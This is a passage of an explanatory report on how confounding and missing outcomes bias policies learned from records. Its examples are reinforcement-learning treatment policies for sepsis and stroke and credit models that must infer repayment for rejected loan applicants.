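The reply about the no-drug policy is less convincing. Komorowski and colleagues explained that importance weighting evaluates this policy only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argued that the same bias can't be raising the AI Clinician's score, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. The explanation is right, but it means that the method can give a high score to a policy that would be lethal for patients in shock. And patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's recommendations may be healthier than others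 in some way that the 750 states don't capture, even though they received drugs.

In *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), Ji, Oberst and colleagues examined individual patients more systematically. They picked cases where a learned sepsis model recommended unexpectedly aggressive treatment or predicted surprisingly good results, and had clinicians compare each patient's simulated course with the real one. The model was biased towards predicting discharge, and sometimes predicted that patients would go home without first coming off vasopressors, which is implausible. It also tended to recommend high vasopressor doses, possibly because few patients had received them in the relevant states. A clinician can spot such errors without knowing the right dose, but would miss a plausible recommendation based on a confounded pattern.

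Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and their critics agreed that it was not ready.

### When to add vasopressin

The most favourable evidence since then concerns the narrower decision of when to start vasopressin in septic shock. Doctors usually treat the condition with another vasopressor, norepinephrine, and may add vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals to learn a rule for deciding each hour whether to start vasopressin. They then tested the rule on data from 10,217 patients at 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

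The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, compared with the 31% who actually received it. It would also have started the drug at a lower median norepinephrine dose, 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. The rule scored better than the doctors under importance weighting. A separate analysis compared patients whose treatment agreed with the rule in a given hour with those whose treatment didn't, after weighting them to balance recorded differences such as organ failure. Agreement was associated with 19% lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

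This is much better evidence than the AI Clinician had. The decision is one yes-or-no choice instead of 25 combinations, and the association with survival appeared in all three outside datasets, so it can't be a quirk of one hospital's records, like the metal markers on the X-rays. But if doctors in all these hospitals respond to something that isn't in the records, the same bias will appear in every dataset. Kalimouttou and colleagues name two candidates they could not include, the source of the infection and how soon doctors brought it under control.

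The researchers calculated how strong such a confounder would have to be. Their result, called an E-value, was 1.46. This means an unmeasured factor could explain away the whole association if it were linked to both following the rule and dying by a risk ratio of 1.46 each, beyond the recorded variables. Applying the same formula to the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect gives about 1.27, so a weaker confounder could make the result statistically insignificant. Severity in the thousand patients had ratios of four or more. Here the researchers had already adjusted for most of severity, but a remaining confounder with ratios of 1.3 to 1.5 is easy to imagine.

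They also ran two falsification tests, which look for associations that shouldn't exist. The first checked whether following the rule predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours. It didn't, but this test couldn't have detected confounding by severity, because hidden severity would raise the risk in odd and even hours alike. The second replaced the learned rule with "start vasopressin two hours after shock begins", which had no clear association with survival (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). This result is more reassuring, because the two-hour rule should also have looked beneficial if early vasopressin were only a sign of attentive doctors.

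The result depended on choices in the analysis. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward the same weight. When they added hospital-level variables in one of the datasets, the odds ratio was 0.87, with an interval that just included 1 (no effect).

The reward used to train the policy subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 for a lower norepinephrine dose, according to *ABC'S of AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for clinicians who read AI studies. Such small rewards can add up over many hours and influence the policy more than intended. Earlier trials had found that vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine, so this reward would favour vasopressin even if the drug saved no lives. The points therefore affected the rule that was learned, although the analysis of deaths used to evaluate that rule doesn't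 depend on them.

Another possible bias would make the rule look better than it is. Doctors who have begun to limit a dying patient's treatment are unlikely to add a second drug. The rule would usually have started one, so these patients' treatment would count as departing from the rule, and most of them would die.

### When falling doses mean comfort care

Doctors also reduce vasopressors when a patient or the family has decided to stop treatment aimed at survival and focus on comfort. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) calls this decision the palliative confounder. The records show the dose falling but contain no label for the reason. This confounder could matter a great deal, because studies of intensive care have found that life support was withdrawn before anywhere from 0% to 84% of deaths.

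The drawing has the familiar shape:

lower dose ← comfort care → death

When doctors cut doses for patients who look close to death, the effect on a learned policy depends on how it learns. A policy that learns from survival will tend to avoid low doses, because many patients who received them died. A policy that imitates doctors may learn to cut the dose in the same situation. Confounding by indication, however, biases a survival-based policy towards less treatment, so the two biases can partly cancel and hide each other.

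The AI Clinician's developers knew about the problem and excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them by the end of the recorded period, and died within 24 hours of that point. This removes the clearest cases but misses patients who lived a little longer and those for whom doctors had ruled out vasopressors from the start.

Ren and Liao trained two models on the Boston records. The first, MedDT, is a transformer (the type of network behind language models) that learns to predict the doctors' doses from the patient's measurements, the earlier doses and the reward still to come. It can copy the earlier doses, as the driving policies copied their last action. The second, HCT-RL, never receives the earlier doses. It also learns from outcomes, with a penalty for unfamiliar actions and extra weight on steps in which doctors gave a drug.

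They then ran three tests on both models, changing a patient's recorded measurements to see how the recommended doses changed. They call this a counterfactual clinical audit.

- The first adds random noise to creatinine, a measure of kidney function, which they considered irrelevant to the decision. Doses should hardly change.
- The second sets lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, to 15 levels from very low to very high. International guidelines recommend using lactate to guide treatment, so doses should rise with it.
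- The third lowers blood pressure, first alone and then together with a rising heart rate and rising lactate. The vasopressor dose should climb more steeply in the second case.

| | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in predicting doctors' doses | 0.0098 | 0.0742 |
| Value by fitted Q-evaluation | 65.29 | 63.43 |
| Average change in dose after noise in creatinine | 0.060 | 0.032 |
| Rank correlation between lactate and treatment | −0.67 | +1.00 |
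| Steeper response when heart rate and lactate worsen too | about none | yes |

MedDT did better than HCT-RL on both standard measures. But as lactate rose, the treatment MedDT recommended fell to about 15% below its starting level, then partly recovered at extreme lactate values. HCT-RL's recommended treatment rose steadily by about 10%. Tested without retraining on newer records from the same hospital, MedDT recommended less vasopressor when blood pressure, heart rate and lactate all worsened than when only blood pressure fell. Ren and Liao did not report the lactate test on those records.

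The audit shows that a model can predict doctors' doses very closely and still respond to a danger sign in a way few doctors would defend. The researchers changed one input and watched the output, as in the test that erased the stop sign from Waymo's simulated scenes. Fitted Q-evaluation gave no warning of this response, although the lead it showed was only less than two points and Ren and Liao give each score a margin of about one point either way.

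### How far to trust the audit

The tests assume the guidelines are correct. That is reasonable for flagging possible problems, but learning from outcomes is meant to find treatment better than current practice, and a policy that had found such treatment could fail the tests. Creatinine also isn't clearly irrelevant, since failing kidneys affect how much fluid a patient can tolerate.

The lactate test also combined the fluid and vasopressor doses into one number, the length of the vector they form. Suppose a policy responds to high lactate by cutting fluid from 3 to 2 and raising vasopressor from 1 to 2, in the model's units. The combined measure falls from 3.2 to 2.8 even though the vasopressor dose has doubled. Ren and Liao describe their result as a reduction in vasopressors, but this test alone can't establish that.

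Ren and Liao acknowledge that changing lactate while keeping everything else fixed creates patients who may not exist, with extreme lactate but an otherwise unremarkable chart. The problem is worse for MedDT because the earlier doses also stay fixed. Its input then describes a patient with dangerously high lactate whose doctors apparently never reacted, and in the records such a patient might well have been receiving comfort care.

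The comparison can't identify which part of HCT-RL made the difference, because the models differ in their inputs, their training goals and their use of outcomes. Training MedDT without the earlier doses would have been a simple test of whether copying was to blame. HCT-RL's weighting could also increase the influence of palliative care, which it is meant to reduce. It gives more weight to actions that are rare for a patient's condition, and stopping a drug in a very sick patient is probably rare.

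Ren and Liao also didn't verify that comfort care caused the reversal. They followed the AI Clinician's procedure for preparing the data, which excludes patients whose treatment doctors had withdrawn, but they don't say whether they kept this exclusion. They could have removed those patients, retrained MedDT and repeated the lactate test. Clinicians' notes in the database might mention a change to comfort care. The reversal could also have arisen because MedDT receives the reward still to come, which reflects whether the patient survived. Patients who survive despite high lactate are probably less ill in other respects and need smaller doses, so the model could have learned the reversed pattern from them. The lactate result comes from one training run per model, and Ren and Liao say its variation between runs needs further study.

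### Measurements from after the dose

Some errors in these records look like confounding but have a different cause. Jeter and colleagues objected that a patient's condition can change a lot within a four-hour step. Blood pressure may collapse and then recover after a vasopressor, all within one step. The average for that step may look normal, so the algorithm learns that doctors give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure.

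If a measurement and a dose come from the same time step, the measurement may already include the dose's effect. The policy then learns from information that the doctor didn't have when choosing the dose. Tang and colleagues reported in npj Digital Medicine in 2026 that this misalignment inflates the results of learned policies. Using only measurements taken before each decision fixes the problem. Recording more about the patient would not help, because no common cause is missing.

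That can introduce a different error if the steps remain long. Frost and colleagues found that averaging in their diabetes simulator made an increase in insulin appear to come before the meal that prompted it, and they recommend keeping the original, irregular times of the decisions. Sun and Tang compared several step lengths in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2026). One-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable overall results, which supports Jeter and colleagues' objection to four-hour steps.

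### Still no trial at the bedside

When the AI Clinician appeared, Medical Xpress (2018) reported that the team planned to trial it in British hospitals. The developers' 2019 reply again called for prospective testing. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) used the AI Clinician's dose suggestions in an experiment based on 24 patient scenarios. Such an experiment can measure how advice affects a prescription, but not whether patients live longer.

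None of the studies described here tested a learned sepsis policy prospectively on patients. In August 2026, Ren and Liao called clinical deployment of such policies "far from reality", and Kalimouttou and colleagues want randomised trials before anyone uses their vasopressin rule at the bedside. Such a trial should be easier to justify than one that sends asthmatics with pneumonia home, because doctors already start vasopressin at very different points and no randomised trial has established which is best.

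## Stroke: a treatment gain that vanished when the reward was corrected

The vasopressin study's weakness was that it could not account for anything the hospitals had not recorded. Hospitals do record stroke severity, but an evaluation can still credit a learned policy for the good outcomes of patients who were never very ill. A study published in August 2026 examined this problem in a Korean registry of 129,033 stroke admissions to 20 hospitals. Its only author works for a medical AI company.

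The main analysis covers 44,894 patients with ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. Doctors chose each patient's drugs twice, in the acute phase and at discharge. The researcher sorted these choices into six strategies, which combine antiplatelet drugs and anticoagulants, both of which prevent clots, with statins, which lower cholesterol. Most patients (59%) went home on two antiplatelet drugs, and 6% received none of these treatments.

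The study compared five families of algorithm. One imitates the doctors, one is a transformer, and three are forms of offline reinforcement learning that discourage drug choices supported by little data. When all five used the same reward, none clearly beat the doctors. The researcher then varied the reward for one of the three, conservative Q-learning. The whole study used 14 reward designs.

### Disability as a reward

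The usual measure of recovery after a stroke is the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The standard reward was based on the negative of a patient's grade after three months, divided by six, so less disability gives a higher reward. The "gain" is the learned policy's estimated value minus the doctors'. The researcher estimated it with fitted Q-evaluation, the model-based method from the sepsis studies.

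The standard gain was +0.0069, or about 0.04 grades of disability per patient. Adding a penalty for patients who worsened soon after the stroke raised it to +0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002. This result would normally count as strong evidence that the policy had outperformed the doctors.

But a patient's disability after three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. The raw reward had a rank correlation of −0.52 with severity at admission. If doctors mostly use one strategy for patients with mild strokes, that strategy will be associated with high rewards whether or not it works, and a policy that recommends it more often can appear to outperform the doctors.

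To remove this influence, the researcher trained a model to predict each patient's disability from 743 recorded features, leaving out the drugs, and subtracted the prediction from the outcome. Two invented patients show the effect:

| | Expected grade | Actual grade | Raw reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild stroke, strategy A | 1 | 2 | −0.33 | −0.17 |
| Severe stroke, strategy B | 5 | 4 | −0.67 | +0.17 |

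The raw reward favours strategy A because its patient ended up less disabled. The corrected reward favours B because its patient did better than expected, while A's did worse. The real prediction model explained 70% of the variation in disability, with each prediction coming from a model trained without that patient's data. The correction weakened the correlation between reward and severity from −0.52 to −0.05.

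| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 | 0.0002 |
| Corrected disability, no penalty | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 | 0.132 |
| Corrected disability and corrected penalty | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 | 0.001 |
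| Corrected disability at one year | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 | 0.843 |

The standard gain in the first row was marginal. Its p-value is far above 0.0036 (0.05/14), a cautious significance threshold for testing 14 rewards. Its interval also overlaps heavily with that of the corrected gain, so the drop from +0.0069 to +0.0033 is weak evidence by itself. The one-year result is more convincing because a clear gain disappears, but it comes from 35,744 of the same patients, so it isn't an independent replication.

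With the raw reward, the policy also seemed to offer more improvement at hospitals whose doctors agreed with it less often (the correlation between improvement and agreement was −0.50). With the corrected reward, this correlation nearly disappeared (−0.03).

### A subtraction that should cancel out

Subtracting a predicted outcome is an older technique. Zhou, Mayer-Hamblett and colleagues (2015), in *Residual Weighted Learning for Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules*, used it to learn treatment rules from randomised trials, where a result that is good for a very sick patient may be poor for a healthier one. They proved that the subtraction makes no difference to which rule is best:

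E[(R − g(X)) / π(A, X) × 1(A ≠ d(X))] = E[R / π(A, X) × 1(A ≠ d(X))] − E[g(X)]

Here R is the outcome, X the patient's features before treatment, A the treatment and π(A, X) the probability that a patient with those features receives it. The rule is d, and the term 1(A ≠ d(X)) selects patients whose treatment differed from the rule's recommendation. The function g can be any prediction from the features. Since E[g(X)] doesn't depend on d, subtracting g shifts every rule's score by the same amount. A policy can't change how ill patients were when they arrived, so expected disability cancels out of any comparison between the policy and the doctors.

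The proof covers a single choice between two treatments. The stroke policy chose twice among six strategies, but 98.3% of its input features hardly changed between the two choices, so the problem was close to a single decision. So if the evaluation had adjusted properly for the patients' condition, correcting the reward should have left any given policy's gain about the same.

The thousand patients from the start of this report show what happens when an evaluation doesn't adjust for severity. Suppose the hospital has now recorded severity. The overall death rate is 42% in severe cases and 9% in mild ones, and the analyst subtracts the expected rate for each patient's severity from that patient's outcome.

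| Deaths among treated patients, compared with untreated | Before subtraction | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling severe and mild cases | 15 points higher | 4.8 points lower |
| Comparing within each severity, then averaging | 7.5 points lower | 7.5 points lower |

In the first row, subtraction corrects the direction of the effect but leaves only 64% of its size. The treated patients were part of the data that produced the expected rates, so those rates already include some of the treatment's benefit. In the second row, the adjustment is already complete, so subtraction changes nothing.

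The fall in the stroke gain therefore suggests that the original evaluation did not fully adjust for confounding. One likely reason is that the policy and its evaluation used 421 features, while the prediction model used 743. A flexible model can also fail to learn the full influence of a feature it includes. The study can't separate these explanations, partly because changing the reward also produced a different policy. Scoring the original policy with both rewards would have been a cleaner test.

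### A new kind of error?

The researcher calls the problem reward-embedded confounding and presents it as an addition to confounding by indication, with severity affecting the reward as well as the doctors' choice of treatment. The direction of the bias also seems to differ, since confounding by indication usually makes a treatment look harmful, but here the confounding made a policy look good.

Despite these two points, severity is an ordinary confounder here, as it was in the hospital example. Severity in the reward favours a strategy only if severity also influenced who received it. If doctors had assigned the strategies by coin flip, the raw reward would have compared them fairly, though with some noise.

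The reversed direction is also familiar. In the hospital's database, confounding made the treatment look harmful and the policy of treating nobody look good. An analyst studying the drug notices the apparent harm, while one studying a policy that avoids the drug notices the apparent benefit. The new name still helps draw attention to the reward, which researchers can change and test, but the remedy is to adjust better for severity.

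### Correcting one part of the reward at a time

A two-by-two experiment was meant to establish which part of the reward had produced the +0.0101. The researcher describes it as crossing raw or corrected disability with a raw or corrected penalty for early worsening. The full table of results, however, has no entry for raw disability with a corrected penalty:

| | Raw disability | Corrected disability |
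|---|---|---|
| No penalty | +0.0069 | +0.0033 |
| Raw penalty | +0.0101 | −0.0065 |
| Corrected penalty | – | +0.0025 |

The reported effects match the first two rows instead. Correcting the disability part of the reward lowers the gain by 0.0036 without the penalty and by 0.0166 with it. The average of these two falls, 0.0101, is the study's main effect (p = 0.001), and their difference, 0.0130, is its interaction effect (p = 0.004). The experiment therefore supports the claim that the gain depended on uncorrected disability and that the penalty strengthened this dependence. A severe stroke makes both early worsening and later disability more likely, so both parts of the reward partly measure stroke severity.

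The study also attributes 218.6% of the change to the disability part. It divides the fall in the second row, from +0.0101 to −0.0065, by the smaller net fall, from +0.0101 to +0.0025, after the penalty is corrected too. The result exceeds 100% because the second correction brings the estimate back up by 0.0090, an increase that is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.279). The separate figures are easier to interpret than the percentage.

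Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran more than 17,000 evaluations of learned sepsis policies and found that, as in stroke, performance varied with the reward. It also varied with the evaluation method, and in some evaluations choosing treatments at random scored higher than reinforcement learning.

### What an E-value of 18 measured

The +0.0101 result had also passed a test for unmeasured confounding, the E-value, which the vasopressin study reported as well. *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) introduced the E-value to measure how strong a confounder would have to be to explain away a result.

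The formula starts from a bound. If a confounder is at most a times as common among treated patients, and multiplies the risk of the outcome by at most b, it can inflate a risk ratio by a factor of at most

ab / (a + b − 1)

Setting a and b to the same value E, and the whole expression to the observed risk ratio RR, gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio below 1, one first takes its inverse. *Website and R Package for Computing E-Values* (Mathur, Ding and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a risk ratio of 1.33, which has an E-value of 2. A confounder that is twice as common among the treated and doubles the risk could produce the whole association, and a weaker one could not. In the hospital's database, treated patients died 1.83 times as often as untreated ones, which gives an E-value of 3.1. Severity's associations with treatment and with death both exceeded 3.1, and together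 they made a beneficial treatment look harmful.

The stroke study's E-value of 18.37 for the gain of +0.0101 is falsely reassuring about confounding. Few confounders are nearly that strong, but the researcher explains that an E-value concerns confounders missing from the data. Severity was in the data, and the bias came from how the analysis handled it.

A simpler reason to distrust the number is how the researcher calculated it. A gain in average reward is not a risk ratio, so the researcher converted it by dividing the gain by its standard error and raising e to that power. The result grows as the estimate becomes more precise, even if the gain stays the same size. The same gain has an E-value of 18, 36 or 302, depending on whether one counts 3, 5 or 15 independent estimates. As VanderWeele and Ding explain, a proper E-value reflects the size of an association, and collecting more data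 can't make it arbitrarily large.

For continuous outcomes, VanderWeele and Ding instead divide the difference by the outcome's standard deviation to get d, then approximate the risk ratio as e to the power 0.91d. A gain of 0.0101 is 0.061 grades, and disability had a standard deviation of 1.7 grades, so d is about 0.036. That gives a risk ratio of 1.03 and an E-value of about 1.2. The conversion is rough because it was designed to compare two groups of patients, not two policies, but an E-value this low would have been a clear warning. The vasopressin result, with an E-value of 1.46, was less fragile.

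The researcher acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and probably too high, and argues that lower values would only strengthen the case against the gain. That is true, but lower values would also remove the main example of a high E-value failing to detect the problem.

VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, recommend comparing even a correctly calculated E-value with how strongly the recorded variables are associated with the outcome. They set no cut-off for a large value. They also recommend a second E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. They warn that even a large value is little evidence of causation if several important confounders are missing.

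### The six-step checklist

From this experience the researcher drew up a checklist for medical policies learned from records:

1. Report fitted Q-evaluation, and don't rely on values read directly off the learned Q-function if they are at least twice as high.
2. Use importance weighting only if the effective sample is at least 10% of the patients.
3. Calculate an E-value, but don't treat a high one as sufficient.
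4. Subtract the expected outcome from the reward and see whether the gain survives.
5. Repeat the analysis with other causal methods.
6. Check whether differences between subgroups are stable, and treat them as hypotheses.

The first step addresses a large overestimate. Values read directly from the Q-function were 5 to 131 times as high as those from fitted Q-evaluation. A policy chooses the action with the highest estimated value, and that estimate is often too high. If six strategies are equally good and their estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of one point, the highest estimate will be about 1.3 points too high on average. A separate evaluation model avoids some of this bias because its errors did not affect the choice of action.

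The study failed the second step. Importance weighting gave one patient a weight of almost a quadrillion and reduced the effective sample to 94 of 44,894 patients (0.21%). This left fitted Q-evaluation as the least bad option.

For the fifth step, the researcher trained two models to predict disability, one on patients sent home with a statin and one on the rest. The difference between their predictions suggested that statins improved the reward by 0.0355. Subtracting expected disability reduced this to 0.0088, and to 0.0029 among the 9,900 patients for whom either choice was reasonably likely. All three figures are statistically significant, so this method left a small benefit where the main analysis found none. However, a breakdown by age and sex, apparently from the same patients and the same kind of model, gives a raw benefit of 0.006 grades, while a reward gain of 0.0355 implies 0.21.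 The comparison can't support either conclusion until this discrepancy is explained.

The researcher applied the checklist to three published studies, including the AI Clinician study, and found that none reported fitted Q-evaluation (or an equivalent) or any of the last three steps. The checklist's questions are sensible, but nobody has yet tested whether policies that pass it do better in trials, and the 10% and twofold thresholds are rules of thumb. All six steps use the same records, so a confounder missing from those records could bias every method in the same direction.

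### How much of a real benefit the correction removed

The correction can remove part of a real effect, as it did for the thousand patients. The share of a constant effect that remains is the average variance in treatment among similar patients, divided by the variance among all patients. In the hospital this was (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64. For statins in the registry it was 0.73, so subtraction would remove about 27% of a constant effect. When the researcher added artificial effects of known size to simulated outcomes, the method underestimated them by 24% to 26%. It also found an effect of 0.026 grades when none had been added, which is larger than the corrected gains of 0.015 to 0.020 grades.

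Losing a quarter could account for much of the fall in the standard gain, since it would have reduced +0.0069 to +0.0050, well within the interval around the corrected +0.0033. But it can't explain the one-year result, where a real gain of +0.0133 should have remained at almost +0.010.

The estimate of a quarter assumes that the prediction used only information from before treatment, but it may not have. The study describes the features as available at admission. Yet when building the policy's inputs, the researcher removed columns from the same set including disability at discharge, severity at discharge and length of stay. For the prediction model, the researcher mentions removing only the six drug columns.

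If the prediction model kept the discharge measurements, expected disability already reflected any benefit of the drugs given in the acute phase, and subtracting it removed that benefit. For drugs chosen at discharge, the patient's condition at that point is a legitimate baseline. The simulations would not have revealed the lost acute-phase benefit, because they added the artificial effect to the three-month outcome and left the discharge measurements unchanged. Retraining the prediction model on admission data alone would show whether the benefit had been removed. Other teams need permission from the registry and its hospitals to try this, since the patient records aren't public.

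### A gain too small to detect

Even if the correction is sound, it does not rule out a benefit. The interval for the fully corrected gain reaches +0.0075, or 0.045 grades per patient. The researcher calls such gains clinically small compared with one full grade, the smallest difference the study treats as important to a patient. But a small average gain can include large benefits for a few patients. If one patient in 22 improved by a whole grade and nobody else changed, the average gain would be about 0.045 grades. The researcher accepts that effects of this size could matter across a whole population.

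An improvement would also have been hard to detect in this registry. Its hospitals are mostly specialist centres that follow guidelines closely, and more than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots, already received anticoagulants. Clot-preventing drugs mainly prevent another stroke, so disability after three months is an indirect measure of their benefit.

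A separate analysis of 32,583 patients looked at new strokes directly and found no significant reduction in ischaemic strokes from any of the treatments compared. Among patients with atrial fibrillation, those on anticoagulants had about one percentage point more recurrent strokes of any kind, even after adjustment. The researcher attributes this to confounding by indication, because the patients given anticoagulants had suffered more severe strokes, and only 527 patients were available for comparison.

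## Lending: repayment is seen only for loans that were granted

A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so its records are less complete than the stroke registry's, which recorded how patients fared whichever drugs their doctors chose. Repayment is a selective label, like a defendant's return for trial, and a credit model has to learn from the applicants an earlier decision-maker approved.

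Suppose 1,000 applicants look alike in a bank's data. Half have a steady job, which the loan officer noticed but did not record, and 5% of them would default. The other half have no steady job, and 25% of them would default. The officer lends only to the first half, so the records show 500 loans and 25 defaults. A model fitted to these records estimates a 5% risk for all 1,000 applicants. If the bank therefore approves them all, 150 of them default, or 15%. Testing the model on held-out loans would not have revealed the problem, because those loans also went only to people with steady jobs.

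The job is an unmeasured confounder, as severity was for the thousand patients. The hospital had outcomes under both actions, but the bank sees repayment only for the loans it granted. Without further assumptions, the rejected half could default at any rate from 0% to 100%, so the default rate from approving everyone could be anywhere from 2.5% to 52.5%.

In real lending, the group whose repayment is unobserved is often the larger one. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembled the 2012 applications to LendingClub, an American online lender. LendingClub rejected 337,277 of the 390,644 applicants (86%). The recorded loan amount also means different things for the two groups. For rejected applicants it is the amount they requested, but for borrowers it may be a smaller amount that the credit department approved.

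If a model approves too many people, the next version can learn from the resulting defaults. But if it wrongly rejects a whole group, there is no repayment data to reveal the mistake, so it can become permanent, as it could for the patients denied ECMO. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) formalises this feedback loop.

The missing outcomes would matter less if the lender had decided only on recorded facts. Then, among applicants with the same features x, acceptance would be unrelated to repayment:

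P(accepted | x, default) = P(accepted | x)

Rejected applicants with those features would default at the same rate as accepted ones. The steady-job example does not meet this condition, because the officer accepted 56% of the people who would repay and 17% of those who would default.

The condition also helps only with applicants whose features match those of somebody the lender accepted. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that this is one reason standard corrections for selection often fail even when nothing is missing from the file. For example, Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, found that among LendingClub's 2014 applications, the lowest credit score on a funded loan was 662, and 66% of the declined applications had a lower score.

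### Filling in the missing repayments

Reject inference means estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid and using those estimates to build or test a credit model. The simplest version scores the rejected applicants with a model fitted to accepted ones, labels them by their scores, and retrains the model on both groups. In the example, the first model predicts a 5% risk for the 500 rejected applicants because they look like the borrowers. The retrained model still predicts 5%, although the bank now has 1,000 labelled cases instead of 500.

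Another version, called parcelling, assumes that rejected applicants are riskier than borrowers with the same score. Assuming they are five times as risky would give the right answer here, but the records contain no evidence for choosing five over two or ten.

A model's predictions for rejected applicants can also be mistaken for evidence that the rejections were correct. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, applied a model fitted to approved applicants to 264 rejected ones. The model rated none of them low-risk, and the study took this as evidence that the rejections were sound and that the model would extend to new applicants. The result shows that the model agreed with the lender's past decisions, but it can't show that the 264 would have defaulted.

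A more ambitious correction uses a "shadow variable", a recorded fact that predicts default but is unrelated to the lender's decision once the outcome and the other recorded facts are taken into account. Bücker re-examined a 2013 study he had co-authored, which tried this on 9,780 applications to a German bank. The bank had accepted 4,000, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The study's shadow variable, months at the current address, had almost no influence on acceptance, but it also hardly predicted default. Its test statistic was 0.33, against a usual standard of 10.

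The data therefore provide very little evidence of how well the bank picked its borrowers. The 2013 estimate was that the odds of acceptance were 939 times as high for a good risk as for a bad risk with the same features. Bücker's approximate 95% range for this ratio is 1.6 to about 630,000.

None of the bank's 13 recorded characteristics would have worked, nor would any of the six he checked at LendingClub. He proved that, under certain conditions, no such characteristic can work. A lender that selects people by predicted default will use whatever helps to predict it, so any useful predictor also affects acceptance. An exception is a characteristic whose effect the lender's model can't represent, such as a U-shaped effect in a model that allows only straight lines.

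An analyst can instead accept a range of answers. If the bank in the example assumes rejected applicants would default at least as often as borrowers but at most five times as often, approving everyone would give a default rate between 5% and 15%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops estimators for bounds of this general kind.

Such ranges can be too wide to show the direction of an association. Bücker allowed a good applicant to be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as a bad one with the same recorded features, compared with 3.4 times in the steady-job example. Under that assumption, of nine characteristics that had looked statistically significant among the German bank's existing customers, only the worst credit-bureau class still had a clear direction.

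### A lender that approved loans at random

A lender can observe the missing outcomes directly by lending to some people its model would reject. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) used these loans to test credit models. Of the randomly approved borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted in the usual way.

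The rest of the dataset can't fully represent the same applicants. It contains 39,579 accepted and 18,047 rejected applications, so even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the overall rate would be only 58%, below the 66% average. Monedo historically accepted 20% to 40% of applications, which suggests that the dataset leaves out many rejections. At those acceptance rates, a 66% average implies that 73% to 84% of rejected applicants would have fallen behind.

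The researchers trained models with nine kinds of correction and scored them on the random loans. The last column gives the share of bad loans if the lender accepts the 20% to 40% of applicants that the model rates safest.

| Training method | AUC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
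| The researchers' own method | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The method labels only some of the rejected applicants, leaving out those who differ most from past borrowers. Only four of the nine corrections ranked better overall than ignoring rejected applicants, and the gains were modest.

Testing was a bigger problem than training. When the researchers estimated a model's AUC from accepted loans alone, the estimate was off by about 0.12 from its AUC on the random loans. The error fell to about 0.01 when they included rejected applicants and repeatedly drew their outcomes at random, using probabilities from an earlier model. In their business simulation, better testing helped the lender decide how many people to approve, which raised the return by up to 5.7 cents per dollar lent, compared with up to 2.1 cents for better training.

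Monedo was a favourable case for this because it decided automatically and its 2,409 recorded features probably covered most of what drove its decisions. For the bank in the example, an earlier model would assign the rejected applicants a 5% risk, and the improved test would repeat the mistake. Kozodoi and colleagues also simulated staff overriding the model because of a fact it lacked. When staff overrode more than about 20% of decisions, an older statistical correction for hidden selection did better than the new method.

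Overrides can still be useful. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes research in which people working with a loan model reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. But a lender that allows overrides should record the reasons for them. Otherwise, each override affects which loans enter the next model's training data for reasons the data doesn't show.

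About 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 randomly approved loans went bad, which hurts borrowers as well as the lender. A lender could reduce the harm by keeping the loans small, or by approving borderline applicants more often than those very likely to default and weighting the results to account for the different approval rates.

### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Past decisions sometimes contain an accidental experiment. If a bank assigns applications to its officers more or less at random, each officer sees about the same mix of applicants. Lenient officers then approve some people whom strict officers would have rejected, and the bank can see whether those people repay.

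Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used this idea to build a method called contraction for cases where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) summarises their finding that algorithms could outperform some judges at reducing repeat offences.

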